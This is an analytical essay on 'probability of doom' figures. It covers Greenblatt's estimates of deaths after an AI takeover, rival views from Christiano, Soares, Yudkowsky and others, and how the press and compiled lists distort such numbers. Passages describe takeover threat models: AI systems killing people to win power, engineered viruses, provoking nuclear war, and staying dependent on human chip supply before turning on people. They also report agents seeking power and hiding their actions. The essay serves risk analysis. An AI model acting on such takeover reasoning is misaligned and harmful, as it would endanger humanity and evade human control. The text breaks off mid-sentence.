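In his notes, Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all of civilization's power on Earth. The definition requires that the systems act egregiously against their developer's intentions and that no other group of humans controls them. He excludes systems that gain power by trading with people and mostly keeping their side of the deal. Gradual disempowerment in which every AI system does what its owner asks would therefore fall outside his estimate.

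His unusually broad definition of death includes people whose minds an AI system changes so drastically, without their informed consent, that they effectively become someone else. If AI systems rewired every brain to approve of AI rule, everyone would count as dead. Uploading (scanning a brain and running a digital copy of it) also counts as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

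Greenblatt defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. If 1,000 people survived in a shelter, the forecasting tournament would count that as extinction, but Greenblatt would not. Greenblatt also counts some extinctions that would happen after the tournament's 2100 cutoff.

Both of Greenblatt's headline figures are conditional on a takeover having happened. A reader who had to check the notes to confirm this asked him to state it in the conclusion. He did so on LessWrong, but the version on Redwood Research's own site still has only the unqualified wording, "we have a ~25% chance of extinction".

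### Three causes of death

| Cause | How people would die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing and holding power | AI systems kill people to win, or to remove a threat afterwards | 5% |
| Industrial expansion | Rapid construction boils the oceans or strips the Earth for energy and materials | 15% |
| Active wishes to harm | AI systems want people dead, or want to change them in ways as bad as death | 4% |

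Greenblatt is least sure how many people would die in the struggle for power. It could be most of humanity or almost nobody, and his estimate is 25% in expectation. This includes deaths from earlier failed attempts by other AI systems. Weaker systems would probably kill more people, because it would be harder for them to win without doing so.

Industrial expansion has the longest calculation. Greenblatt thinks it would kill everyone by default, as a side effect, unless the AI systems had some reason to keep people alive. He gives an 85% chance that they have at least a slight reason, and a 20% chance that a slight reason is not enough:

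0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

He also sees a 30% chance of much stronger concern, meaning that the systems would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on human survival. This lowers the 20% to about 15%:

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

That leaves 28% of takeovers in which nothing protects people from the expansion. Some AI systems might not aim to expand quickly, so Greenblatt lowers this to a 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the 15% chance of extinction. Expected deaths from expansion are about 30% of humanity: 15 percentage points from extinction, 7 from other takeovers in which most people die, and 7 from takeovers in which fewer die.

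The possibility that AI systems would actively want to harm people adds little to the risk. They might develop odd preferences about humans because humans feature so heavily in their training, or they might hurt people to carry out a threat against somebody else. Greenblatt gives an 8% chance that such motives kill many people, including a 4% chance of extinction. He suspects that most systems would drop such a specific preference after thinking about it.

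The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. Allowing for overlap lowers the total slightly:

1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 22%

Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he estimates that about 35% of people die:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

He doesn't show how he arrived at the 35%, but his other numbers imply almost the same figure. With the extinctions removed, the struggle for power kills about 21% of people, expansion about 16%, and hostile wishes perhaps 3%. If these are independent, the share who die is

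1 − 0.79 × 0.84 × 0.97 ≈ 36%

Greenblatt's 50% is an average over very different futures, not a prediction that a typical takeover would kill four billion people and spare the rest.

His estimates have also changed over time. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he gave a 50% chance that AI systems kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%. In the discussion below the 2025 notes, he became more pessimistic again, giving perhaps a 35% chance that rapid expansion kills most people and a 25% chance of something close to extinction. If that 25% also refers to expansion alone, the overlap calculation gives about a 32% chance of extinction from all three causes combined.

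### What it would cost to spare people

The 85% chance of slight concern has the largest effect on the estimate because Greenblatt, like Nesov, thinks AI systems would give up very little by sparing people. The main loss would come from delay, since the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach. Greenblatt estimates that protecting people would delay the systems' spread through space by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. That would lose well under a billionth of the resources the systems could ultimately reach.

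The share of their resources that AI systems would need to preserve humanity depends on what they save. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth. They could use less by wrecking the planet and keeping people in shelters. Keeping only digital copies of people might take about a trillionth.

Paul Christiano had made the same argument in his reply to Soares. He estimated that leaving humans alive would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources, and pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano argued that because the share is so small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh it, so the debate should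 be about whether AI systems would have such a preference.

An AI system might not spare people even if doing so took very little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky considers an AI system that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. People also could not count on trading for the sunlight, because a superintelligence could probably use it to produce anything they offered more efficiently.

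Greenblatt and Christiano can accept all of this, because their argument depends on AI systems caring slightly about humans, and Yudkowsky's example is about systems that don't care at all.

Greenblatt thinks AI systems might keep people alive either because they care about people a little or because somebody else might reward them for it. The second reason includes trade with aliens the systems meet later and "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, an AI system might spare humans because it expects civilizations elsewhere to treat defeated AI systems better if those systems would have been merciful had they won. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his hope to trade and 40% to the systems' own preferences.

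Most of the argument depends on trade, which is a strange basis for it. One commenter noted that some buyers might prefer humans frozen in storage to humans living their lives. Greenblatt answered that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people consider nearly as bad as death.

### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt's 20% covers three ways in which AI systems could care slightly and still let people die during the expansion.

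The systems might be impatient and care far more about a month's delay than about losing a few distant galaxies. He considers this less worrying than it sounds, because impatient systems would gain less from a takeover and be more willing to accept a deal with humans instead.

Several AI systems might also be racing one another. A month's delay would make almost no difference to a civilization in the long run, but a system that falls a few days behind its rivals could lose most of its share of resources. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares, usually the more pessimistic of the two, expects one system to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doubts that there would be long fights over resources. His scenario therefore removes one of the main causes of death in Christiano's.

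Finally, the systems might fail to keep people alive by mistake or because they never get around to it. Greenblatt admits that people and organizations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks AI systems managing a vast industrial expansion might do better.

Slight concern for humans would do even less to prevent deaths during the takeover itself, when only strong concern would protect people. A system that values human survival at a billionth of its resources would still kill people if that raised its chance of winning by more than a billionth.

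### Whether a slight concern earns a slight share

One critic of the notes thought the 20% was backwards, and that slight concern for humans would fail by default. In the critic's example, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would not spend 1% of their budget on apples. They would buy only peaches, unless they also wanted variety. Similarly, an AI system that mildly prefers a universe with humans might always find something it would rather do with the resources.

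The amounts are tiny only as fractions. If about four billion galaxies are within reach, a billionth of them is four galaxies, or some 400 billion stars. A commenter on Redwood Research's site unintentionally showed how much this matters. To illustrate slight concern, the commenter imagined an AI system that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would cost this system as much as losing eight million stars:

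8 billion ÷ 1,000 = 8 million

The commenter took this as a case in which the system would spare humanity. But if sparing humanity meant giving up 400 billion stars, the system would kill everyone, because that is 50,000 times what it was willing to give up. Even a trillionth of the resources, or 400 million stars, would be 50 times too many.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which a system would give up a billionth of its resources no matter how much it had. Many people seem to care this way. Even those who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that this may be a quirk of human minds, and that a superintelligence would have little reason to share it.

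A system can also care slightly about only a limited number of things. If it used a billionth of its resources on each of a billion things, it would have nothing left for its main goals. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Arnault, who would run out of money before he had spent $77 on each of three billion things. So the argument for survival works only if people are among a fairly small number of things that AI systems care about, which is plausible for systems trained on human writing but far from certain.

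Greenblatt later put the chance that AI systems care enough for their own reasons at about 35%, where "enough" means spending more than a ten-billionth of their resources. He put the chance that trade would give them an adequate reason at about 75%, provided that they care about such trade and nobody pays more for another outcome. If the two were independent and those conditions always held, the chance of at least one would be

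1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%

This figure nearly matches his original 85%, but it is an upper limit in practice because the conditions may fail and, as Greenblatt accepts, the two sources are linked. Anyone who becomes less confident that AI systems will be kind should also expect less kindness from distant trading partners.

The commenter with the imaginary star-using system put the chance that an AI would have even slight concern for humans, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. The breakdown was about 1% for preferences left over from training, 1% for acausal trade with humans who solved alignment in another branch of history, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. The commenter reasoned that if developers could make an AI system care about actual people, they could probably have prevented the takeover too. In the commenter's view, a failed attempt would more likely produce a system that fills its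 computers with crude simulated humans who praise it all day.

If Greenblatt's 85% were 15% instead, rapid expansion would kill everyone in most of the other 85% of takeovers, and his estimate would be close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Nobody has evidence that could settle whether 85% or 15% is closer to the truth, because both describe the preferences of systems far more capable than any that people have studied.

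### The case for total extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI system completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy to get started faster. If it then enclosed the sun, anything still alive would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described human deaths as a side effect of AI systems using the world's resources for their own ends.

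Christiano thought this was the least likely of the main routes to mass death. He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions, and that Soares had not explained why the figure should be 50% instead of 1%. He feared war between AI systems, weak systems that carry out threats or can't otherwise make themselves safe from humans, and systems with particular preferences, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. Another commenter responded to the point about rival superintelligences by saying that several AI guards for every human would use far less than a trillionth of the resources.

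Much of the apparent disagreement between Soares and Christiano disappeared when Soares explained his claim. The essay covers only AI systems that are indifferent to humans, and the two largely agree about those. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI system would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation, which he did not count as letting people live. He also found it plausible that an AI system would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he did not rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo.

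People still dispute whether an AI's slight concern would extend to actual people and what they want. Soares argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details of how humans happen to work, so a mind that differed in those details would probably end up with something people wouldn't recognize as kindness. Christiano replied that when people try to help another creature and see that it hates the help, they usually try something else. He saw no reason to think AI systems were almost certain to lack this kind of respect, although humans are the only example of it so far.

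The 2025 book applies Soares's view to any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. The book therefore claims both that such a system would take over and that the takeover would kill everyone. An online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, gives two main reasons for the second claim: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and AI systems are unlikely to care about them even slightly.

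Another supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that few of the ways an AI could care about people are the right way. Even an AI system that spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want" could interpret that phrase in many ways. Its other preferences would also distort the result, much as people who love nature might still want to remove its cruellest parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares list some possibilities as illustrations, not predictions. The table applies Greenblatt's definition of death to five of them.

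| What the AI system does | Does it count as death? |
|---|---|
| Grants anyone's wish, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | Yes, as extinction |
| Edits people to suit its own preferences | Yes, if the changes are drastic and people did not agree |
| Scans everyone's brain and leaves the digital copies to fend for themselves | Yes, unless people would accept this on reflection |
| Governs people permanently by the values of the 2020s | No |
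| Fulfils people's spite and cruelty as well as their better wishes | Only for those whom others kill |

The narrow-target argument is therefore better at showing that survivors would lead poor or stunted lives than at showing that nobody would survive. Someone who fully accepted it could still expect billions of people to survive a takeover.

Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save them. They give no number there for the chance of survival.

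### Killing on the way to power

Several critics think Greenblatt underestimates deaths during the takeover itself. One argued that any AI system weak enough to worry about human resistance would do best to release an engineered virus once it had enough robots to manage without people. Another suggested that an AI could provoke a nuclear war, since nuclear weapons threaten humans more than machines.

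Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill under a quarter of humanity. He also pointed to human coups, which tend to kill few people because bloodshed provokes resistance. An AI system that is steadily gaining power has little reason to carry out a massacre that would alert everyone to the danger. A commenter pointed out that the comparison with coups is weak because people who seize a country usually want a population to rule, and AI systems might not need one.

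John Clark Levin, who in 2026 put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89% of humanity, thinks Greenblatt's distribution gives too much weight to takeovers that kill about half of all people. He argues that people would fight rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and would either stop the AI systems early or give them a reason to exterminate everyone. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to hold death rates down until they fail, after which deaths rise sharply. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He adds that AI systems may behave irrationally, in which case calculations about galaxies would not predict what they do.

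If Levin is right about how deaths are distributed, the chance of extinction could change while expected deaths stay the same. Suppose a takeover kills half of humanity on average, but always kills either everyone or almost nobody. The chance of extinction would then be 50%, twice Greenblatt's figure. Levin's argument is most convincing for deliberate extermination by a system with far more power than it needs, and less convincing for a weaker system that kills many people in a war and stops once the survivors surrender.

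A post from AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, gives a reason for AI systems to delay killing people. Yudkowsky once wrote that losing to a powerful AI system could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead "within the same second". The post argues that killing everyone so suddenly would probably doom the system too, because it would still need people to run power plants and make chips. Advanced chips last about five to seven years and come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the knowledge involved exists only in engineers' heads. A system could learn to do this work itself, but it would need to practise first, and people would notice an AI system running its own chip factories more easily than they would detect hidden goals.

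The argument assumes the system has long-term goals and so needs to survive. Without such goals, it would have less reason to protect itself, but also less reason to kill everyone for their resources. One reader complained that the post overstates the obstacles because it never seriously imagines how a clever system would get around them. Even if the post is right, it shows only that the system would need people for a while. This could give humans time to regain control, but it could also just delay the deaths until the system has built its own factories.

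### Which decisions depend on the answer

Like Christiano, Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change much. He says that on most outlooks, people should act nearly the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%, because even a takeover that everyone survives would leave humans without power and probably make the future much worse. He says the number does matter for one kind of work, on measures that could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts, such as an engineered pandemic, even if AI systems took over in the end.

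The number of deaths also matters for what campaigners can honestly tell the public. One critic of Soares argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The critic said it would therefore be misleading to tell them that death is nearly certain if the true chance was closer to 50%, even if the speaker considered losing control of the galaxies about as bad. Soares denied misleading anyone. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humans would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely.

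## What well-known individual figures meant

Few of the best-known individual figures come with reasoning as detailed as Greenblatt's. Most began as a sentence in an interview or a social media post, and other people then copied the number without the sentence. The table covers statements by nine people, including Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute; Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy; and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. A blank cell means the statement, as reporters and compilers reproduce it, does not settle the point.

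| Person | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | | |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024, his own view | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | | |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024, allowing for other people's views | 10–20% | The same | | |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | 50% | | | Somebody builds superintelligence |
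| Holden Karnofsky, 2022 | 10–90%, the range he found reasonable | AI takeover | | Transformative AI arrives very soon |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 | Nearly 100% | AGI kills "literally everyone" | | |
| Yann LeCun, 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wipes us out | | |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | None (all things considered) |

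Only the two statements from September 2026 have a horizon, and only Christiano's row has no blanks.

Amodei told a reporter in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That phrase would cover extinction or a permanent dictatorship, and perhaps an economic collapse. In the same conversation, he also warned that white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Windows Central described the figure as the chance of a "disastrous outcome", which is no more specific. Readers can conclude only that Amodei's probability of extinction was at most 25%.

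Bengio's 20% allows for the possibility that powerful AI doesn't arrive. He told Australia's ABC News that he had combined several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI reaches human level within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people then turn it against humanity. If every catastrophe he had in mind needs human-level AI within that decade, his figure given such AI would be

20% ÷ 50% = 40%

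Irving's 50% is conditional on superintelligence. He looks two and a half times as pessimistic as Bengio in a ranking, but much of that gap may come from this condition.

Hinton's two figures come from the same question-and-answer session. He thought the risk was above 50%, and lowered it to 10–20% because other people put it lower. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote the higher figure next to a different statement, in which Hinton said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. These two differ in wording and horizon, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from deference to others. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* has him at 10–20% for extinction within three decades. That fits the advice to governments, because at a constant yearly risk, 10% over 20 years becomes about 15%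 over 30:

1 − 0.9^(30/20) ≈ 15%

Scribner reports that in August 2026 Hinton repeated his estimate of 10–20% and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

In 2022, Karnofsky wrote about how people might align transformative AI if it came very soon. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover in that situation under 10% or over 90%. That range is not an estimate, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists him at 50%, the midpoint. He may well have believed 50%, but he could have written the same sentence if he had believed 15% or 85%.

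The definition of doom matters least for Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of extinction. His estimate leaves out the condition that someone builds superintelligent AI, but readers can infer it from the title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

LeCun's position is harder to determine. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives his figure as under 0.01%, and he compared the danger with an asteroid wiping us out. By 2026 he said doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is a much weaker claim. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, so someone who gave AI doom a 1% chance could agree with LeCun's later statement, even though 1% is a hundred times his earlier limit.

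The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson is unusual in openly saying that his estimate depends on the definition of doom. In 2023 he gave a 2% chance that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction. In October 2026 he gave 5–50%, depending on what "doom" means, and counted every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal part. Some of the rise may also reflect a change of mind.

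### What happens to a figure in a list

The campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* ranks people's estimates by size, alongside the risks of Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumping. PauseAI warns that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon, but the ranking still encourages readers to compare the entries. One entry is the average from the 2021 survey about lost future value. Some of the futures those respondents counted might kill nobody, so their average is not directly comparable to the risk of dying from a gunshot wound.

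Grey and Segerie give similar warnings about definitions and horizons. But they introduce their list by calling the AI researchers' mean of 14.4% a risk of extinction, although the survey also counted severe disempowerment.

Four lists give Christiano's probability of AI doom as 10%, 10–20%, 46% and 50%, and each figure comes from a real source.

| Figure | What Christiano was estimating |
|---|---|
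| 10% (2019) | How much worse the future is, in expectation, because people fail to align AI |
| 10–20% (2023) | An AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead |
| 46% (2023) | Irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of powerful AI |
| 50% (2023) | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level |

The three figures from 2023 come from Bove's article and Christiano's own breakdown. The 10% is an expected loss rather than a probability, so it could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. A reader comparing these lists might think that Christiano kept changing his mind, or might place him beside Bengio in one ranking and beside Irving in the next. An older copy of PauseAI's list includes a useful note that his cumulative risk reaches 50% at human-level AI, but a footnote in another list wrongly attributes about 20% to human extinction, when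 his 20% was for the death of most people.

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* handles this better, with a column for what each person was estimating. The page is an unfinished draft, last edited in December 2023, but it shows how much a bare number can hide. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, for example, divided the outcomes for this century as follows. These are the ones that count towards his risk from AI:

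| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A rogue AI system takes sole control of the world | 13% |
| Broadly aligned AI, but people cause an existential catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds | 7% |
| A group of people deliberately takes over the world using AI | 4% |
| A rogue AI system causes complete human extinction | 1% |
| A group of people takes over using AI and causes complete human extinction | 0.2% |

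Wildeford's total is 25.2%, of which extinction makes up only 1.2 points. (He later revised the total to 22%.) His total would rank well above Hubinger's "over 10%", but this breakdown gives a far lower probability to the outcome Hubinger named.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. His 50% is the chance of AI systems "wiping us all out" over "an undefined time period". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80% and added that two years earlier he would have said about 20%, but his full sentence doesn't define the outcome.

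### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own figure. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years.

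Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon, Hubinger and Marks. Each gave a different time horizon, Marks described a broader outcome than the other two did, and only Hubinger gave a probability. The article's opening sentence combines their statements into a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was Coxon's horizon and not Hubinger's.

When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He reasoned that AI systems may fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that this could produce superintelligence soon afterwards. Developers train today's agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power and hide what they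 have done. If people build superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and "if that happens then most people could die."

Christiano put no probability on those deaths. His figures for losing control imply that he expects the annual risk to rise, since a constant 4% a year would reach only about 11.5% in three years, not the 15% he gave. Someone could accept everything he said and still put extinction at 1%. Hubinger's claim was only about extinction, so the two warnings are compatible, but neither confirms the other.

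Some reporters distinguished loss of control from extinction, and others didn't. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Christiano on losing control and on most people dying, separately from Hubinger's figure. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, opens by saying that leading figures had backed the extinction warning, then turns immediately to Christiano. The summary under the headline quotes him accurately on loss of control, but a reader who saw only the headline would count him as a second person warning of extinction.

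Among the articles that covered Hubinger alone, GDN Online (2026) kept the number, outcome and horizon, and added that he considered the risk from existing models low and hadn't explained how AI might kill everyone. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, also kept the word "over". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, left it out and described the danger as one that would arise "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which may be the source of that phrase. But he hadn't made his figure conditional on missing safeguards, and the phrase suggests that ordinary precautions would remove the risk. These articles are too few to show how the press as a whole reported such figures, but the most common change in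 them was to the horizon or the condition, and only Chivers blurred the outcome.

According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano saw a one in three chance in November that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year unless developers slow down. That is eight times his September figure for losing control within a year, but it covers only whether AI systems would have that ability, not whether they would use it. The September figure also allowed for a slowdown, while the November one assumes there isn't one. Listing 33% as his probability of doom would therefore introduce a new error.

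### Whether to give a number at all

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to all such figures, even well-defined ones. Gold argues that the public assumes a 10% figure from someone who leads alignment science at Anthropic is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton concedes much of this in his remark about wild guesses. Christiano tried to prevent the misunderstanding by explaining that his numbers are subjective beliefs and don't come from a precise model, though he put both the numbers and the explanation in a footnote.

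Leaving numbers out also creates ambiguity. Without the footnote to Christiano's statement, readers would have only "meaningful risk", which one person might take to mean 1% and another 50%.

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King recommends reserving probabilities for listeners who are used to them, and naming the exact event. He argues that the term persuades almost nobody else. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI may kill everyone odd, so they tend to reject the two together. Campaigners won attention for climate change and nuclear war while leaving most of their probabilities in academic work. King adds that a high P(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which distorts what people report and gives opponents an easy target. For a general audience, he suggests ordinary language, such as saying that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven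 technology.

One commenter thought this would invite the reply that every technology is risky and we are still alive, which is hard to answer without probabilities. Another doubted that dropping the term would make the group less of a target, since believing that AI might well kill everyone sets people apart far more than the phrase does.

Coxon's resignation accidentally tested the advice. He accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives", almost exactly King's wording, and his post drew more than 110 million views, so plain language can spread. But Axios thought the warning became much more explosive once Hubinger backed it, and McGreevy and Maxwell put Hubinger's number in their headlines.

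A further complaint in the discussion of King's post is that these estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, so that 10% could mean almost anything. Another commenter replied that the factor should apply to the odds instead of the percentage. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Ten times lower is 1 to 90, and ten times higher is 10 to 9:

1 ÷ 91 ≈ 1%

10 ÷ 19 ≈ 53%

This is a very wide range, but it still excludes both LeCun's figure and Yudkowsky's.

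### Asking what people should do

The scientist Michael Nielsen declines to give a probability of doom because he thinks the concept treats the future as something that just happens to us. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he points out that people's choices can make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He grew frustrated with the phrase "probability of doom" when he kept hearing staff at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect. He thinks the phrase is useful for marketing but hinders understanding.

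A probability can allow for people's choices, as Christiano's do, but readers can't tell from a single figure how much it depends on them. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave gave three figures for the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm: 60–70% without AI safety efforts, 30–40% with a middling amount and 10–20% in the best case. This answers most of Nielsen's objection, because readers can see how much Gleave expected safety efforts to lower the risk. However, compilers have to choose among three numbers, and "a significant risk of harm" is an even vaguer outcome than doom.

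Yudkowsky's alternative starts with the choice of policy, by asking for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. Readers found this question hard to answer. He didn't specify whether the policy should come from the United Nations, American regulators or the AI companies. Several measures might work only in combination, and no policy would reduce the risk to zero, so people would need to agree on how much remaining risk counts as prevention. One reader compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for fifty years. Another defended asking for the probability of AI takeover, because people working to prevent a takeover need to know how that probability varies with the difficulty of alignment and the precautions companies take.

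The policy question also works poorly in Nesov's invented dialogue, in which Alice reports 90% and Bob 5%, although both expect humans to lose power and neither worries much about extinction. If asked what would prevent extinction, both could answer that little is needed, so they would seem to agree without discovering what divides them. Asking each for a probability of disempowerment would reveal that they share a forecast, and asking whether to build AI anyway would then reveal their disagreement.

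### Maps of the disagreement

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built an interactive map in 2026 in which users give many small estimates instead of one. Herrington describes it in *We made a map of the doom debate*. The user chooses an event and a period, then divides possible futures into those where AI makes the event more likely and those where it doesn't. The map adds up the risk from both groups, as the formula for deaths with and without a takeover does.

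Further branches distinguish between dangers from a single AI system and dangers involving several, and between harm that a system expects and harm that it causes by mistake. Herrington's team had paid little attention to well-meaning AI systems that make catastrophic mistakes until they drew the tree. The software also calculates which branch accounts for most of the difference between two users' estimates. A separate label records whether a figure is the user's own view or allows for factors outside their model, such as other people's opinions, so Hinton could enter both of his figures and label each accordingly.

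The definition of doom is also a label, so changing it from "everyone dies" to "existential catastrophe" changes the text on the tree but not the probabilities, which the user has to work out again. Alice and Bob would need to check that they had picked the same label before comparing results. A single tree with separate nodes for extinction, a takeover that people survive and a loss of control that they reverse would avoid this, and the probabilities of the three outcomes would have to be consistent. It would take longer to fill in, though, and each extra node would add another rough guess.

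People may not agree on which boxes the map should include. Several readers thought the existing branches about what an AI system knows or expects were irrelevant to their forecasts, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, how hard alignment is and whether governments will step in. The map also includes ready-made entries for prominent figures, which an AI system estimated from their public statements. Herrington warns that those people have not endorsed them. Users who quote these entries as real estimates will repeat the mistake of the lists in much finer detail.

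On September 9, 2026, the developer of the website 15.ai posted on X that their P(doom) was below 1%. In a one-sentence post the next day, they restated it as the probability that humans are extinct by 2100 because of AI, and explained that they expected people to keep finding ways to intervene. This defined the outcome, cause and time horizon, and showed that the figure allowed for people's efforts to prevent disaster.

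## Expected loss for people alive today

Even a clearly defined probability of doom isn't enough to work out how much harm to expect, because the harm also depends on what the outcome does to each person. *Present-generation accounting* counts only losses to people alive now, not to anyone who might be born later. Philosophers call the outlook behind it "person-affecting". *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* introduces this outlook with a 1973 slogan from Jan Narveson, who favoured making people happy but was "neutral about making happy people".

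The simplest version counts only deaths. For the imaginary forecaster in the first section, three outcomes kill a noticeable share of humanity. Outcome A kills everyone, B kills 70% and D kills 20%. Multiplying each share by its probability gives the expected deaths:

(0.05 × 100%) + (0.04 × 70%) + (0.04 × 20%) = 5% + 2.8% + 0.8% = 8.6%

With eight billion people alive, that is about 690 million deaths, though none of the six outcomes kills exactly that many.

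Outcome C, in which AI systems take over and confine humans to the solar system, adds nothing to the total, though it makes up half of the forecaster's 18% probability of takeover. By this measure, a policy that prevented outcome C and changed nothing else would have no value. A policy that halved the death toll in outcome D would save an expected 32 million people, or 0.4% of humanity.

Given a takeover, the imaginary forecaster expects 43% of humanity to die on average (7.8 ÷ 18), a little below Greenblatt's 50%. The second forecaster in that example also gave takeover an 18% probability but thought it would kill everyone, so their expected deaths overall are at least 18% of humanity.

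The 8.6% applies to people alive today only if the disaster comes soon. The forecaster's horizon is 2100, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average person's remaining life expectancy at about 40 years. If half the people alive today died of other causes before the disaster, expected deaths from it would fall to 4.3% of today's population. The victims among them would also be older, so each would lose fewer years of life.

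### When survivors lose something too

People who survive a takeover may still lose self-government, or live worse than before. To include this, the forecaster can express each survivor's loss as a fraction of the loss from dying. Permanent AI rule affects everyone in outcome C and the surviving 30% in outcome B:

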